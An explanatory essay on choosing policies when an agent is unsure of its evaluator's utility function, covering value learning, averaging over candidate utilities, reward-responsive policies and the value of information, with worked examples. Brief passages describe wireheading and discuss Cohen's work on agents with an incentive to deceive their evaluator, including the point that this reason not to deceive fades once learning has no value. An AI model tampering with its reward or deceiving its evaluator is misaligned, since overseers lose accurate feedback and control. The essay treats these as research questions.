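# Choosing policies when the evaluator's utility function is uncertain

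## The agent, the evaluator and the unknown utility function

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Most of it assumes that the agent knows what it wants. Sometimes, though, an agent acts for someone else without knowing exactly what that person wants. Examples include a human assistant in the first week of a job and a computer program whose designers could not write down everything they care about. Much of the literature on this problem comes from artificial intelligence research, where the problem is called value learning.

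The evaluator is the person or system whose interests the agent serves. She does not give the agent a full description of what she values, so it must infer this from the feedback she gives as it acts for her. The difficulty is deciding how to act while still learning her values, and in particular how much later actions should depend on the feedback.

### Utility, reward and two kinds of uncertainty

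Suppose a host cooks dinner for a guest on three evenings and does not know her tastes. The host is the agent and the guest is the evaluator. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as what is on the table, in as much detail as the problem requires. A *utility function* gives each sequence of states a number for how good it is for the evaluator. It scores whole sequences because the guest may enjoy curry on Monday but be sick of it by Wednesday.

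A *reward* is the number the evaluator reports at a step, such as a score out of ten that the guest gives after each meal. It is evidence about utility, not utility itself. A guest with a heavy cold may give a low score to a dish she would normally love, so a host who cares about her will not try to maximise the score. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that uses rewards as evidence about utility. (Wireheading means an agent tampering with its own reward signal instead of doing its task.) The paper's example is a chess program that does not know at first which board positions are winning and infers this from the rewards it receives.

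Many papers use "reward function" for what the evaluator really wants, a usage that is easily confused with the numbers she reports. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, uses "true reward function" for the designer's preferences over outcomes, and models it as a random variable because the agent does not know it. The agent in that paper maximises a single proxy, an approximation that might come from the designer's choices between pairs of partial trajectories. An agent can instead keep a set of candidate utility functions and assign each a probability.

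The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives the candidates before it sees any reward. Small examples in the literature usually have two candidates. *reward function learning the value function* describes a domestic robot that can specialise in cooking or washing, whose owner has switched it on but not yet told it which to do. In a grid world from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent can collect money, which counts if the right career is banking, or a stethoscope, which counts if the right career is medicine. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each career a probability of one half of being the right one.

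Uncertainty over utility functions is different from uncertainty about events. Whether the old stove will work tonight is uncertainty about an event, and the host can settle it by inspecting the stove. The host may also be unsure whether the guest likes chilli, which is uncertainty about how good an outcome is. Settling that requires information from the guest, because inspecting the stove or the stew won't reveal it.

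Both kinds enter the same calculation. Say the stove works with probability 0.9, and that if it fails the two of them eat bread, worth 0 to the guest whatever her tastes. If it works, a hot stew is worth 10 to a guest who loves chilli and −6 to one who cannot stand it, and the host thinks the two equally likely. The stew's *expected utility*, the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then

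0.5 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (0.9 × −6) = 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8.

The inner products average over what may happen, and the outer sum averages over what the guest may want.

For a problem with several steps the agent compares policies instead of single dishes. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the agent's action for every history it may observe. Write π for a policy, U for a candidate utility function, p(U) for its prior probability, and s for a sequence of states. Then

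EU(π) = Σᵤ p(U) × Σₛ P(s | π, U) × U(s),

where P(s | π, U) is the probability that the sequence s comes about if the agent follows π and U is the evaluator's true utility function. It may look odd that U appears in this probability, since a guest's tastes do not alter the workings of a stove. They do alter the scores she gives, and if the host's cooking on Tuesday depends on Monday's score, they alter what ends up on the table.

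*What is ambitious value learning?*, which uses a closely related model, simply assumes that this is the quantity to maximise, but notes that people often justify the assumption by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to that theorem, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks the gambles as if by expected utility, for some utility function. The theorem concerns a single set of preferences, so averaging over several candidate functions also requires assuming that a utility of 10 under one means as much as a utility of 10 under another.

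### Three parties and one history

Michael Cohen's forum post *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes a problem with three parties. The agent chooses actions, the environment returns observations that carry information about the state of the world, and the evaluator returns rewards. All three see the same history of actions, observations and rewards, so neither the agent nor the evaluator has private information about what has happened. Cohen wanted to construct an agent with no obvious incentive to deceive the evaluator, and he relies on the agent's utility depending on the state rather than the reward.

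In Cohen's construction, the agent and the evaluator share a history but may hold different beliefs about the state of the world. The world is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the system moves from state to state and each party has to infer the current state from observations. The agent is jointly uncertain about the initial state, what the evaluator believed about the initial state, and which computable utility function she has. It assumes that her rewards reflect her own beliefs about which states the world has passed through, and those beliefs may be wrong.

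The agent fixes a *horizon*, the number of steps it will take into account. At the start, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility over that horizon, and then follows it. The policy can make later actions depend on earlier rewards. For example, a host can decide on Sunday to "serve curry on Monday, and if she scores it above five, serve something hotter on Tuesday." The agent cannot pick a separate policy for each utility function, because it does not know which one is true. It has to use one policy for all the candidates, and can adapt to the true function only by responding to the rewards.

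### Dewey's value learner

The idea of giving an agent many utility functions goes back at least to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was writing about reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. He argued that maximising reward does not match human goals, so very capable agents of this type would often work against those goals. In place of reward, he proposed "a pool of possible utility functions", in the words of LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Value Learning*, which quotes the paper. Each function has a probability that depends on the agent's history of interaction with the world.

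The agent chooses by looking ahead. For each action open to it, it considers every complete history h that might follow, and computes

Σₕ P(h | past, action) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h).

The weight on each utility function is P(U | h), the probability the agent would assign to it after the whole of h, rather than the probability it assigns today. *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is either at home or at work, the drone considers the two equally likely, and it can find out which is true at a small loss of utility. Suppose delivery to the right place is worth 1, delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and finding out reduces utility by 0.1. If the drone scores its plans with today's equal weights, each destination is worth 0.5 even in a future where it has learned the answer, so finding out appears to waste 0.1. If it scores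 each future with the weights it would have in that future, finding out and then flying to the right place is worth 0.9, more than the 0.5 it expects from guessing, so it finds out first.

This sum equals the earlier formula for EU(π) if the agent starts from a fixed prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. One formula averages over histories first and the other over utility functions first, but the order does not matter because, under Bayes' rule, the probability of a history times the probability of U given that history equals the prior probability of U times the probability of the history given U. Dewey's utility functions apply to the agent's interaction history, whereas Cohen's apply to states of the world, so Cohen's agent also has to average over the states it may have passed through without knowing it.

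Dewey's proposal has a large gap, which his abstract acknowledges. Value learners can learn any initially unknown utility function, he writes, so long as their designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". Cohen also points out that Dewey does not specify what counts as observational evidence of utility, and so does not settle how to calculate P(U | h). One host might take a clean plate as evidence that the guest liked her dinner, another the polite remark at the door, and a third only the score. Even if all three began with the same candidates and the same prior, and watched the same evening, they could end it with quite different beliefs about her.

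To close the gap, a designer has to specify how probable each reward would be if a given utility function were the true one. Bayes' rule then determines how an observed reward changes the probability of each utility function. Cohen's construction specifies these reward probabilities in one way, and he reports that several simpler ways did not seem to work.

### Policies that ignore rewards and policies that respond to them

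A *constant policy* takes the same action at every step. In the example of the host and the three dinners, the host would serve lamb curry on all three evenings. A *reward-blind* policy is one whose actions do not depend on rewards. Every constant policy is reward-blind, and so is a varied menu of curry, then soup, then a roast that the host writes in advance and keeps to whatever the guest thinks. A reward-blind policy can still depend on other observations. For example, the host can switch from the roast to soup because the oven has broken, as long as the guest's scores never change the menu.

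A *reward-responsive policy* is one whose later actions depend on the rewards so far. For example, the host serves curry on Monday, then makes a hotter or milder one on Tuesday depending on the score. Monday's curry both feeds the guest and shows what she likes. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) similarly describes how any agent that maximises expected return while unsure of the reward function acts both to obtain reward and to gather information that will help it obtain more later. A *test action* is an action that the agent takes at least partly to learn from the resulting reward.

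Responding to rewards is not necessarily better. The sandwich drone did better by asking, but it could ask before it flew anywhere, and it lost only a small, known amount by doing so. The host learns about the guest's tastes only by serving her a dish, so if she hates chilli, Monday evening is already spoiled by the time the host finds out.

### The number-line example

A small example from the discussion of Cohen's post has this feature and is simple enough to work out by hand. There are eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and the agent starts at 0. At each step it chooses an action, also numbered 0 to 10, which takes it to the state with the same number, whatever state it was in before. The agent and evaluator then both observe that number, so both always know the state.

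The evaluator has one of two utility functions, and the agent's prior gives each a probability of one half:

- U₊, the sum of the states visited;
- U₋, the negative of that sum.

If the agent goes from 0 to 3 and then to 7, the path is worth 10 under U₊ and −10 under U₋. After each move, the evaluator reports a reward. The basic version has a horizon of two actions, and the evaluator truthfully reports what each new state adds to her utility. When the agent arrives at 3, she reports 3 if her function is U₊ and −3 if it is U₋.

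Each action has exactly one result, which everyone sees, so the agent is uncertain only about whether high numbers are good or bad. The evaluator has two possible utility functions, one the exact opposite of the other. This is an extreme case, and real problems are seldom so simple, but it is useful at this stage because any advantage of one policy over another must come from how it handles the unknown utility function.

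Excluding policies that choose at random, there are 11 constant policies, such as "always 4", which gives the path 0, 4, 4. There are 11 × 11 = 121 fixed sequences of two actions, including the constant ones. Letting the second action depend on the first reward adds another 1,100 policies. A first move to any of the ten states from 1 to 10 can bring either of two rewards, and there are 11 × 10 = 110 ways to assign different second actions to the two. A first move to 0 adds no policies of this kind, because the reward is 0 under both functions.

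Can any of those 1,100 reward-responsive policies beat the best constant policy, and if so by how much? Knowing the true utility function before the second action would be useful. But the agent has to make its first move without knowing it, and every first move that brings an informative reward also takes the agent to a state that may be bad for the evaluator.

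## Finding the best policy that ignores the rewards

Suppose the host decides in advance to ignore the guest's scores. The host still does not know what the guest likes, and so needs a menu that does well on average across the tastes she might have. Finding one is no harder than planning a menu for a guest whose tastes are known, because the host can average the candidate utility functions into one and plan for that.

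### The averaging result

The *mean utility function*, written Ū, gives each sequence of states the average of its scores under the candidates, weighted by the prior:

Ū(s) = Σᵤ p(U) × U(s).

Now take a policy under which each sequence of states has the same probability whichever candidate is true. For such a policy P(s | π, U) does not vary with U, so we can write it as P(s | π), and the earlier formula for expected utility becomes

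EU(π) = Σᵤ p(U) × Σₛ P(s | π) × U(s).

The order of addition makes no difference here, and P(s | π) is the same in every term of the sum over U, so it can move outside that sum:

EU(π) = Σₛ P(s | π) × Σᵤ p(U) × U(s) = Σₛ P(s | π) × Ū(s).

The last expression is the expected utility the policy would have if the evaluator's utility function were known to be Ū. Among policies that meet the condition, the best is therefore the one with the highest expected utility under Ū. The agent can find it by solving one planning problem instead of one for each candidate utility function.

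We can check this quickly with the hot stew. Its mean utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. The stove works nine times in ten, so the result is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the same as in the longer calculation.

Reward-blind policies meet the condition if the evaluator's utility function affects only her rewards. This holds in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, where the next state depends on the current state and the action, and the observation depends on the state. The agent can still respond to a broken oven, because the guest's preferences do not affect how often the oven breaks. Choosing among policies at random cannot beat the best of them, because the mixture's score is the average of their scores.

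### The same result for reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for an agent that learns by watching an expert. Their reward function, which gives each state a number, serves as the utility function here. The agent starts with a prior over reward functions and assumes that the expert is more likely to take an action the higher its long-run value to the expert. As it watches the expert act, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It must then choose its own policy while still unsure of the reward function.

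Their proof rests on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward function. Let R be the list of the rewards of all the states, and let each step into the future count for γ times as much as the step before, with γ below 1. The value of policy π from starting state s is

V(s, R) = w(s, π) · R,

where w(s, π) lists how often the policy can be expected to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The dot means that one multiplies each state's weight by its reward and adds up the products. The weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on R. Averaging over reward functions therefore leaves them alone and replaces R with its mean.

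For example, suppose there are two states, X and Y, and γ is 0.5. An agent that starts in X and stays there gives X a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it moves to Y after the first step and stays there, X and Y each get a weight of 1. The expert either values X at 4 and Y at 0, or X at 0 and Y at 2, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. The mean rewards are therefore 2 for X and 1 for Y. Staying is worth 2 × 2 = 4, which equals the average of its values under the two reward functions, 8 and 0. Moving is worth 2 + 1 = 3, the average of 4 and 2.

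Policies in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem map states to actions, so they cannot react to rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also make a broader claim about how far a policy's value falls short of the best possible from each starting state. They use a norm to combine these shortfalls into one number, and claim that the optimal policy for the mean reward function minimises that number's expected value for every norm. This is true if the norm adds the shortfalls, but it can fail if the norm takes the largest.

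For example, suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. The policy that is optimal for their mean falls short by 10 from one starting state under the first function and by 10 from a different starting state under the second, so its largest shortfall is 10 under both. Another policy falls short by 11 and 10 from these two states under one function and by nothing under the other. Its total shortfall is worse on average, at 10.5 against 10, but its largest shortfall averages only 5.5. An agent that maximises expected utility needs only the linear step, which is sound.

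Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, apply the idea to problems with too many states to list. They use tasks with known rewards to train a model to predict a state's reward from recordings of how someone behaved in the task. Their sample algorithm minimises the model's squared error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions approach the mean reward function given the behaviour. A robot can then train on the predicted rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues consider only settings where a person first provides the behaviour and the agent then acts. The mean is the right target in these settings because the agent receives no further evidence about the person's goals while it acts.

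### The number line and a compromise

In the number-line example, any path whose states add up to n has an expected utility of 0.5 × n + 0.5 × (−n) = 0. All 121 fixed sequences therefore score 0, including "always 4" and going to 3 and then 7. Always choosing 10 makes the evaluator either 20 better off or 20 worse off, while staying at 0 makes no difference to her, but the two policies have the same expected utility.

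This tie requires an exactly even prior. If U₊ has probability 0.6, the mean utility of a path is 0.6n − 0.4n = 0.2n. The best reward-blind policy is then to always choose 10, which scores 4. If U₊ has probability 0.4, the mean is −0.2n and the agent should stay at 0.

In the number-line example averaging cancels everything out. More often it picks out a compromise. Suppose the host can cook one of three dishes, and that the guest has one of two equally likely utility functions, U₁ and U₂:

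| Dish | U₁ | U₂ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a hot curry | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B, a plain fish | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, a roast chicken | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The host should cook the chicken, although it isn't the guest's favourite under any of the possible utility functions. A host who tried to work out the guest's most likely tastes and then cook her favourite dish would never choose it. If the probability of U₁ rises to 0.55, for example, that host would cook curry, which has an expected utility of 5.5, while the chicken still has 6. The chicken remains the better choice until one of the functions has a probability above 0.6.

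Ramachandran and Amir give a related reason for preferring the mean. In problems like theirs, the probabilities typically have several separate peaks, so the most probable reward function represents them worse than the mean does. No actual guest has the tastes described by the mean function, but this doesn't matter because the host only uses it to compare menus. The comparison requires a common scale for U₁ and U₂, and Boutilier (2003) warns that choices based on "expected expected utility" are sensitive to how one represents the utility functions.

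### When the agent can do no better

Sometimes the agent can only use a reward-blind policy. The simplest case is when no reward arrives before the last choice. If the host has to do all the shopping on Sunday and can only afford the ingredients for one menu, the guest's score on Monday comes too late to change anything. If the evaluator in the number-line example reported both rewards after the second move, the agent could not carry out any of the 1,100 reward-responsive policies, and only the fixed sequences would be left. With a horizon of one action, every policy is reward-blind, however informative the evaluator's report is.

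Rewards can also be useless even when they arrive in time. Suppose the evaluator reports 3 when the agent reaches 3, whether she likes high numbers or hates them. The agent can follow a rule such as "go to 10 if the reward is above 2", but it will then go to 10 under both utility functions. The averaging result covers this policy too, because its condition concerns the probabilities of state sequences, not whether the agent looks at the rewards. An agent facing this evaluator cannot do better than 0.

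In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives an example of two hypotheses that the agent cannot distinguish by any experiment. They are the same in how actions change the world but differ in which states are good, and those states look identical to the agent. If the first hypothesis is correct, the agent should always take one action, and if the second is correct, it should always take the other.

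Rewards that an agent never perceives directly are much more common than rewards it cannot investigate. Kosoy's example of the common kind is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but someone could measure it, so she may have reason to pay for an investigation. If she instead cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition made no difference to anything else in the world, she could only go by her prior.

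Kosoy also defines a "perceived effective reward", which replaces the unseen reward with its expected value given the agent's beliefs. This leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so policies keep the same ranking. However, it can change the *Bayesian regret*, which is the expected gap between the agent's utility and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start.

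In the example of dishes A, B and C, a host who knew the guest's tastes would cook her favourite and score 10, so the regret of cooking the chicken is 10 − 6 = 4. If the host replaces both utility functions with their mean before measuring regret, even a host who knew her tastes could score no more than 6, and the regret appears to be 0. Using the mean still gives the right dish, but the measured regret leaves out the loss from not knowing what the guest likes.

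In many problems, the agent can find out some things but not others. If the guest gives her last score before going to bed, the host may learn from her scores whether she likes chilli but not whether coffee after dinner will keep her awake. The host can then average over the two possibilities about coffee from the start, separately for the case where she likes chilli and the case where she does not. In general, if two candidates give every reward and every other observation the same probability, then any policy leads to the same distribution of state sequences under both. The agent can therefore replace them with their weighted mean and do no worse, even if it intends to respond to rewards.

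### Where the averaging result stops

Ignoring rewards does not guarantee that the condition holds, because the evaluator's tastes can affect the world in other ways. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses how the state of the world carries information about what people want. People have changed their surroundings to suit themselves and continue to do so. Evolution has also fitted human desires to the world. For example, people want oxygen, and the air contains it.

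Marklund and colleagues define *orthogonal value* as the expected value of a very simple random trajectory that is independent of the true reward function. Because of this independence, the averaging result applies, and the orthogonal value equals the trajectory's expected value under the mean reward function. What happens in the world when no agent is present is usually not independent of the true reward function, and they expect it to be worth far more than the orthogonal value.

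An agent can allow for what people did in the past by using the state it finds to update its prior, then averaging over the utility functions with the new probabilities. Allowing for an evaluator who keeps acting is harder. Suppose the host serves a mild stew and leaves a bottle of hot sauce on the table. A guest who loves chilli will use it, and a guest who hates chilli won't. The stew has a utility of 10 with sauce and 0 without for the guest who loves chilli, and −6 with sauce and 8 without for the guest who hates it. Each guest gets the stew she prefers, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

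The mean function gives the stew a very different average value of 3. It values the stew at 2 with sauce and 4 without, and the host thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If the alternative were a roast worth 5 to either guest, a host who relied on the mean would wrongly choose the roast.

Responding to rewards makes the path depend on the utility function, as the bottle does, but through the agent's own behaviour. Take the number-line policy "go to 3, then to 10 if the reward is positive and to 0 if it is negative". Under U₊ the path is 0, 3, 10, and under U₋ it is 0, 3, 0. The path 0, 3, 10 has probability 1 under U₊ and 0 under U₋, so P(s | π, U) cannot move outside the sum over U, and the proof fails at that step. The mean function assigns both paths a utility of 0, but the policy's true expected utility is 5, the average of 13 under U₊ and −3 under U₋.

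The size of the error has an exact formula. Let P̄(s) be the probability of a sequence averaged over the candidates. Then for any policy,

EU(π) = Σₛ P̄(s) × Ū(s) + Σₛ Covᵤ(P(s | π, U), U(s)).

Covᵤ is the covariance across the candidates, which is positive when a sequence tends to be more probable under the utility functions that score it highly. In the hot sauce example, the covariance is 4 for the stew with sauce and 2 for the stew without it, and adding these to the mean function's 3 gives the correct 9. When the condition holds, every covariance is zero and only the averaging result remains. The sum of the covariances can also be negative. For example, a host who mistook low scores for praise would keep serving hot curry to the guests who hate it, and would do worse than the mean function predicts.

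## Finding the best policy that responds to the rewards

On the number line, going to 3 and then to either 10 or 0, depending on the reward, scores 5, while every policy that ignores the reward scores 0. A short calculation is enough to check whether any other policy does better.

### Solving the number-line example

Suppose the agent first moves to 5 instead of 3, and again goes to 10 after a positive reward and to 0 after a negative one. Its path is worth 15 under U₊ and −5 under U₋, so the expected utility is

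0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.

The score is the same as before, although the two totals are further apart. Here are the totals for several first moves, with the same rule for the second:

| First move | Total under U₊ | Total under U₋ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | −3 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 5 |

The first move adds as much under U₊ as it takes away under U₋, so it doesn't change the expected utility. The gain comes from the second move, which adds 10 under U₊ and loses nothing under U₋. A larger first move would widen the gap between the two totals without changing their average. A first move to 0 gives no information about which utility function is correct, so the second move is a guess with an expected utility of 0.

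Responding to the rewards is no advantage in itself. Write b₊ for the state the agent goes to after a positive reward and b₋ for the state it goes to after a negative one. Since the first move cancels out, the expected utility of any reward-responsive policy is

0.5 × b₊ − 0.5 × b₋ = (b₊ − b₋) / 2.

Of the 1,100 reward-responsive policies, 550 have b₊ above b₋ and beat the constant policies. The other 550, with b₊ below b₋, do worse than an agent that ignores the rewards. The worst go to 0 after a positive reward and to 10 after a negative one, and score −5. Only ten policies reach 5, one for each first move from 1 to 10.

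The forum comment that introduced the example gave the policy that starts with 5 and said it should be easy to see that this policy is optimal. With two moves, its optimality follows from the formula, because b₊ cannot exceed 10 and b₋ cannot fall below 0.

The agent makes its first move before any reward arrives, so it goes to the same state a under both functions, and the move contributes 0.5a − 0.5a = 0. Choosing a at random doesn't help, because the probabilities are the same under both functions. Each later move contributes at most 10 under U₊ and at most 0 under U₋, so at most 5 on average. Over T moves, no policy can therefore score more than 5(T − 1). An agent achieves this optimal score by first moving to any state from 1 to 10, then going to 10 on every later move if the first reward was positive, or to 0 if it was negative.

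An agent that knew the true function from the start would score 10T under U₊ and 0 under U₋, an average of 5T. An agent that has to find out averages 5 less, whatever the horizon, because it makes one move before it knows which function is true. It therefore averages 5 out of a possible 10 with two moves, and 45 out of 50 with ten. Each extra step it spends at 0 before the test lowers its average by another 5.

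### Working backwards from the last move

We could solve the number-line problem by inspection, but larger problems need a method. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* gives a second way to write the agent's choice of policy, which alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what the agent may observe next.

The calculation begins with the last move. For every history that could precede it, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. No later reward can influence this move, so the agent can plan for the mean utility function, using the updated probabilities as weights. Once it has the best last move for every history, it can calculate the value of each possible second-to-last move, taking into account how the resulting reward would guide the last one. It continues in this way back to the first move.

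On the number line with two moves, a reward of 5 raises the probability of U₊ to 1. The mean utility of going to state n is then n, so the agent goes to 10. After a reward of −5, the mean utility is −n, so the agent goes to 0. After a reward of 0, the probabilities are still even, so every state has a mean utility of 0. Working backward from these results gives a first move to 5 a value of 5 and a first move to 0 a value of 0.

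The number of histories grows quickly with the horizon. With ten moves there are 11¹⁰ fixed sequences, about 26 billion, not counting policies that respond to rewards. On the number line, the agent can avoid most of this work because utility is a sum over steps. Two histories that leave the agent with the same probabilities and the same number of moves left have the same best continuation, so the agent needs to find it only once.

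### The argument that the evaluator makes no difference

In the discussion of Cohen's post, one reader had argued that the evaluator was irrelevant to what the agent should do. This is plausible if we fix the initial state, the evaluator's prior beliefs about it, and her utility function. Utility depends only on the states, and her rewards do not change the state, so the best policy given these facts is the same whatever she reports. For example, the agent should always go to 10 if high numbers are good and stay at 0 if they are bad.

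The reader later withdrew the argument because the agent has to choose one policy for all the cases. It must learn from the evaluator which case it is in before it can do what suits that case.

The mistake amounts to swapping two operations. Let EU(π | U) be the expected utility of policy π if U is the true function. An agent that could choose a policy separately for each function would get

Σᵤ p(U) × max_π EU(π | U),

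which is 10 on the number line with two moves. An agent that has to choose one policy for all of them gets

max_π Σᵤ p(U) × EU(π | U),

which is 5 if the evaluator reports after the first move and 0 if she reports nothing. The two expressions are equal only when a single policy is best under every candidate that has positive probability. Otherwise, how close the agent can come to the upper figure depends on what the evaluator's rewards reveal and how early they do so.

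### Why the option to respond cannot lower the optimum

An agent that sees rewards can ignore them, so every reward-blind policy is also available to it. Its best policy is therefore at least as good as the best reward-blind one. This holds for any number of moves and candidate functions. It also holds when learning means giving up some utility, because each policy's expected utility already includes that loss.

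The optimum is strictly higher only if some reward would change the agent's best action. If the same continuation is best after every reward the agent could receive, the agent can choose it in advance and do just as well.

An agent following the best reward-blind policy might never receive the reward that would change its action. On the number line, staying at 0 is as good as any other reward-blind policy, but an agent that stays there never gets a reward that gives it a reason to leave. It has to choose a different first move because of what it might learn.

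### The value of one observation

A simpler problem shows where the gain comes from. The agent will see one reward r and then choose one action a, and U(a) is the utility of that action under U. If the agent has to choose before seeing the reward, the most it can expect is

max_a Σᵤ p(U) × U(a).

If it can see the reward first, it chooses the best action for each reward, and expects

Σᵣ p(r) × max_a Σᵤ p(U | r) × U(a).

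The *value of information* is the second of these amounts minus the first. For the second move on the number line, it is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) − 0 = 5. For the host choosing between dishes A, B and C, it is 4, which is the regret of cooking the chicken without knowing the guest's tastes.

The value of information is never negative. After any reward, the best action given that reward is at least as good as the action that was best without it. This remains true when we average over the rewards, and the average for the action chosen without the reward is its original expected utility. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

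*The Value of Knowledge* by Skyrms also gives the proof as a graph, with the probability of U₊ along the bottom and the expected utility of the next move up the side. Each action's expected utility is a straight line. An agent that has to choose now takes the action whose line is highest at its current probability, and the highest pieces form a line that bends upwards. If the agent will learn the true utility function before choosing, its expected utility lies on the straight line that joins the two ends of the bent line. The vertical gap between these two lines is the value of information. In the number line example, the straight line runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. When the two utility functions are equally likely, it is at 5 and the bent line is at 0, so the value of information is 5.

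This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024), Good proved that a coherent agent following Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey wrote a version in the 1920s, in a note first published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

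Graves (1989) points out that Good considers someone who already has a piece of evidence and is deciding whether to disregard it. Whether to gather evidence is a separate, earlier decision. On the number line, an agent that has moved to 5 and received a reward is in Good's position, and it cannot gain by disregarding the reward. Before its first move, it must decide whether to go somewhere informative, and for this it needs to know how the trip itself will affect the evaluator's utility. Here the trip happens not to lower that utility on average, so the agent has reason both to gather the evidence and to use it.

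The result also concerns expectations before the evidence arrives. If the true function is U₋, the agent that moves to 5 ends with −5 and would have done better to stay at 0, but moving was still the right choice given what it knew.

### When learning changes nothing

Evidence that identifies the evaluator's utility function has no value to the agent if it doesn't change which actions are best. Suppose the evaluator in the number-line example values a path either by the sum of its states or by the sum of their squares. The best policy is to go to 10 twice, which is worth 20 under the first function and 200 under the second. The first reward, 10 or 100, identifies the function, but 10 is the best next state under both, so an agent that knew the function from the start would follow the same policy.

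*Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997) states the general condition that a free experiment is strictly worth doing if and only if at least one possible outcome could change the agent's choice. However, if a reward only makes a second action as good as the original choice, the agent might switch but would gain nothing. Responding to rewards therefore has positive value only if, for every action the agent could fix in advance, some possible reward would make another action strictly better.

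Whether a small change in belief has any value depends on how finely the agent can adjust its actions. Skyrms reports that Ramsey assumed the agent chooses quantities it can vary continuously. Under that assumption, the best quantity shifts with every change in probability, so any relevant evidence has some value.

Suppose the host is deciding how much chilli to use, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a guest whose ideal amount is either 0 or 1. The loss is 100 times the square of the distance from her ideal. If the two are equally likely, the best amount is 0.5, with an expected loss of 25. If a score moves the probability that she wants the full amount to 0.55 or 0.45, the best amount moves to the same number and the expected loss falls to 24.75, so the score is worth 0.25. The same score would be worth nothing to a host choosing between the curry, the fish and the chicken, because the chicken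 would still be the best dish.

Two observations can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose the guest likes fish and chilli independently, each with probability one half. On Wednesday the host can make a fish curry, worth 10 if she likes both and −20 otherwise, or a roast worth 5. If the host learns only that she likes fish, the curry has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so the host still makes the roast. The same is true if the host learns only that she likes chilli. If the host will learn whether she likes each, the curry becomes the better choice in one case out of four, and the expected utility rises from 5 to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25. A host who valued each score by itself would ignore both. The backward calculation avoids this error because it values each reward together with everything that could follow it.

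### Comparing one evaluator's reports with another's

Good's theorem compares some evidence with none. The statistician David Blackwell had asked more generally when one source of evidence is better than another for everyone, whatever decision they face. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with signal μ as with signal ν exactly when someone with μ could produce ν from it by adding randomness.

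One direction is easy to prove. An agent that sees μ can use it to generate a copy of ν, randomizing if necessary, and then follow whatever policy would have been best with ν, so it cannot do worse with μ. It is harder to prove the other direction, that if nobody can produce ν from μ in this way, ν is better for some decision. Good's result is the special case in which ν carries no information, because anyone can produce an uninformative signal from any other signal.

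In the number-line example, one evaluator reports the exact change in her utility, another reports only its sign, and a third reports only its size. The agent can work out the sign and the size from the exact change, so the exact report is at least as useful for any decision. The sign is enough to choose the next move, so it has the full value of 5. The size has no value, because the agent already knows how far it has moved.

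Some sources cannot be ranked against each other. A guest's score for fish soup may show whether she likes fish, and her score for a spicy broth may show whether she likes chilli. The host cannot derive either score from the other. Which score is more useful depends on whether the next decision is about fish or chilli.

A similar comparison underlies Cohen's conjecture that his agent will not try to deceive the evaluator. He argues in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* that rewards reveal more about her utility function when her observations reveal more about the state, so the agent has a reason to keep her well informed. But by the reasoning above, this reason is only as strong as the value of what the agent could learn. If the agent is already sure of her utility function, or if every remaining candidate favours the same action, more informative rewards would not help it choose, and it no longer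 has this reason to inform her.

### What the theorem assumes

If an agent is free to ignore rewards, its best policy is always at least as good as the best policy that ignores them. Under several assumptions, Good's theorem gives the stronger result that looking before choosing is at least as good as choosing now.

The agent must have the right model of how the evaluator produces rewards. Suppose it believes that she reports gains as positive numbers, but she reverses the sign. Under U₊ it moves to 5, sees −5 and goes to 0, for a total of 5. Under U₋ it moves to 5, sees 5 and goes to 10, for a total of −15. It expected an average of 5 but gets −5, and would have done better to ignore her. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, note that Blackwell's analysis likewise applies to people who know the information structure, meaning how likely each signal is in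 each case. They study decision makers who know it only in part, and for whom the value of information also depends on their attitude to ambiguity. Cohen acknowledges a similar mismatch in his own construction. His agent believes that the evaluator produces rewards by applying a utility function to a sample from her beliefs about the state, but a human evaluator would not produce them that way.

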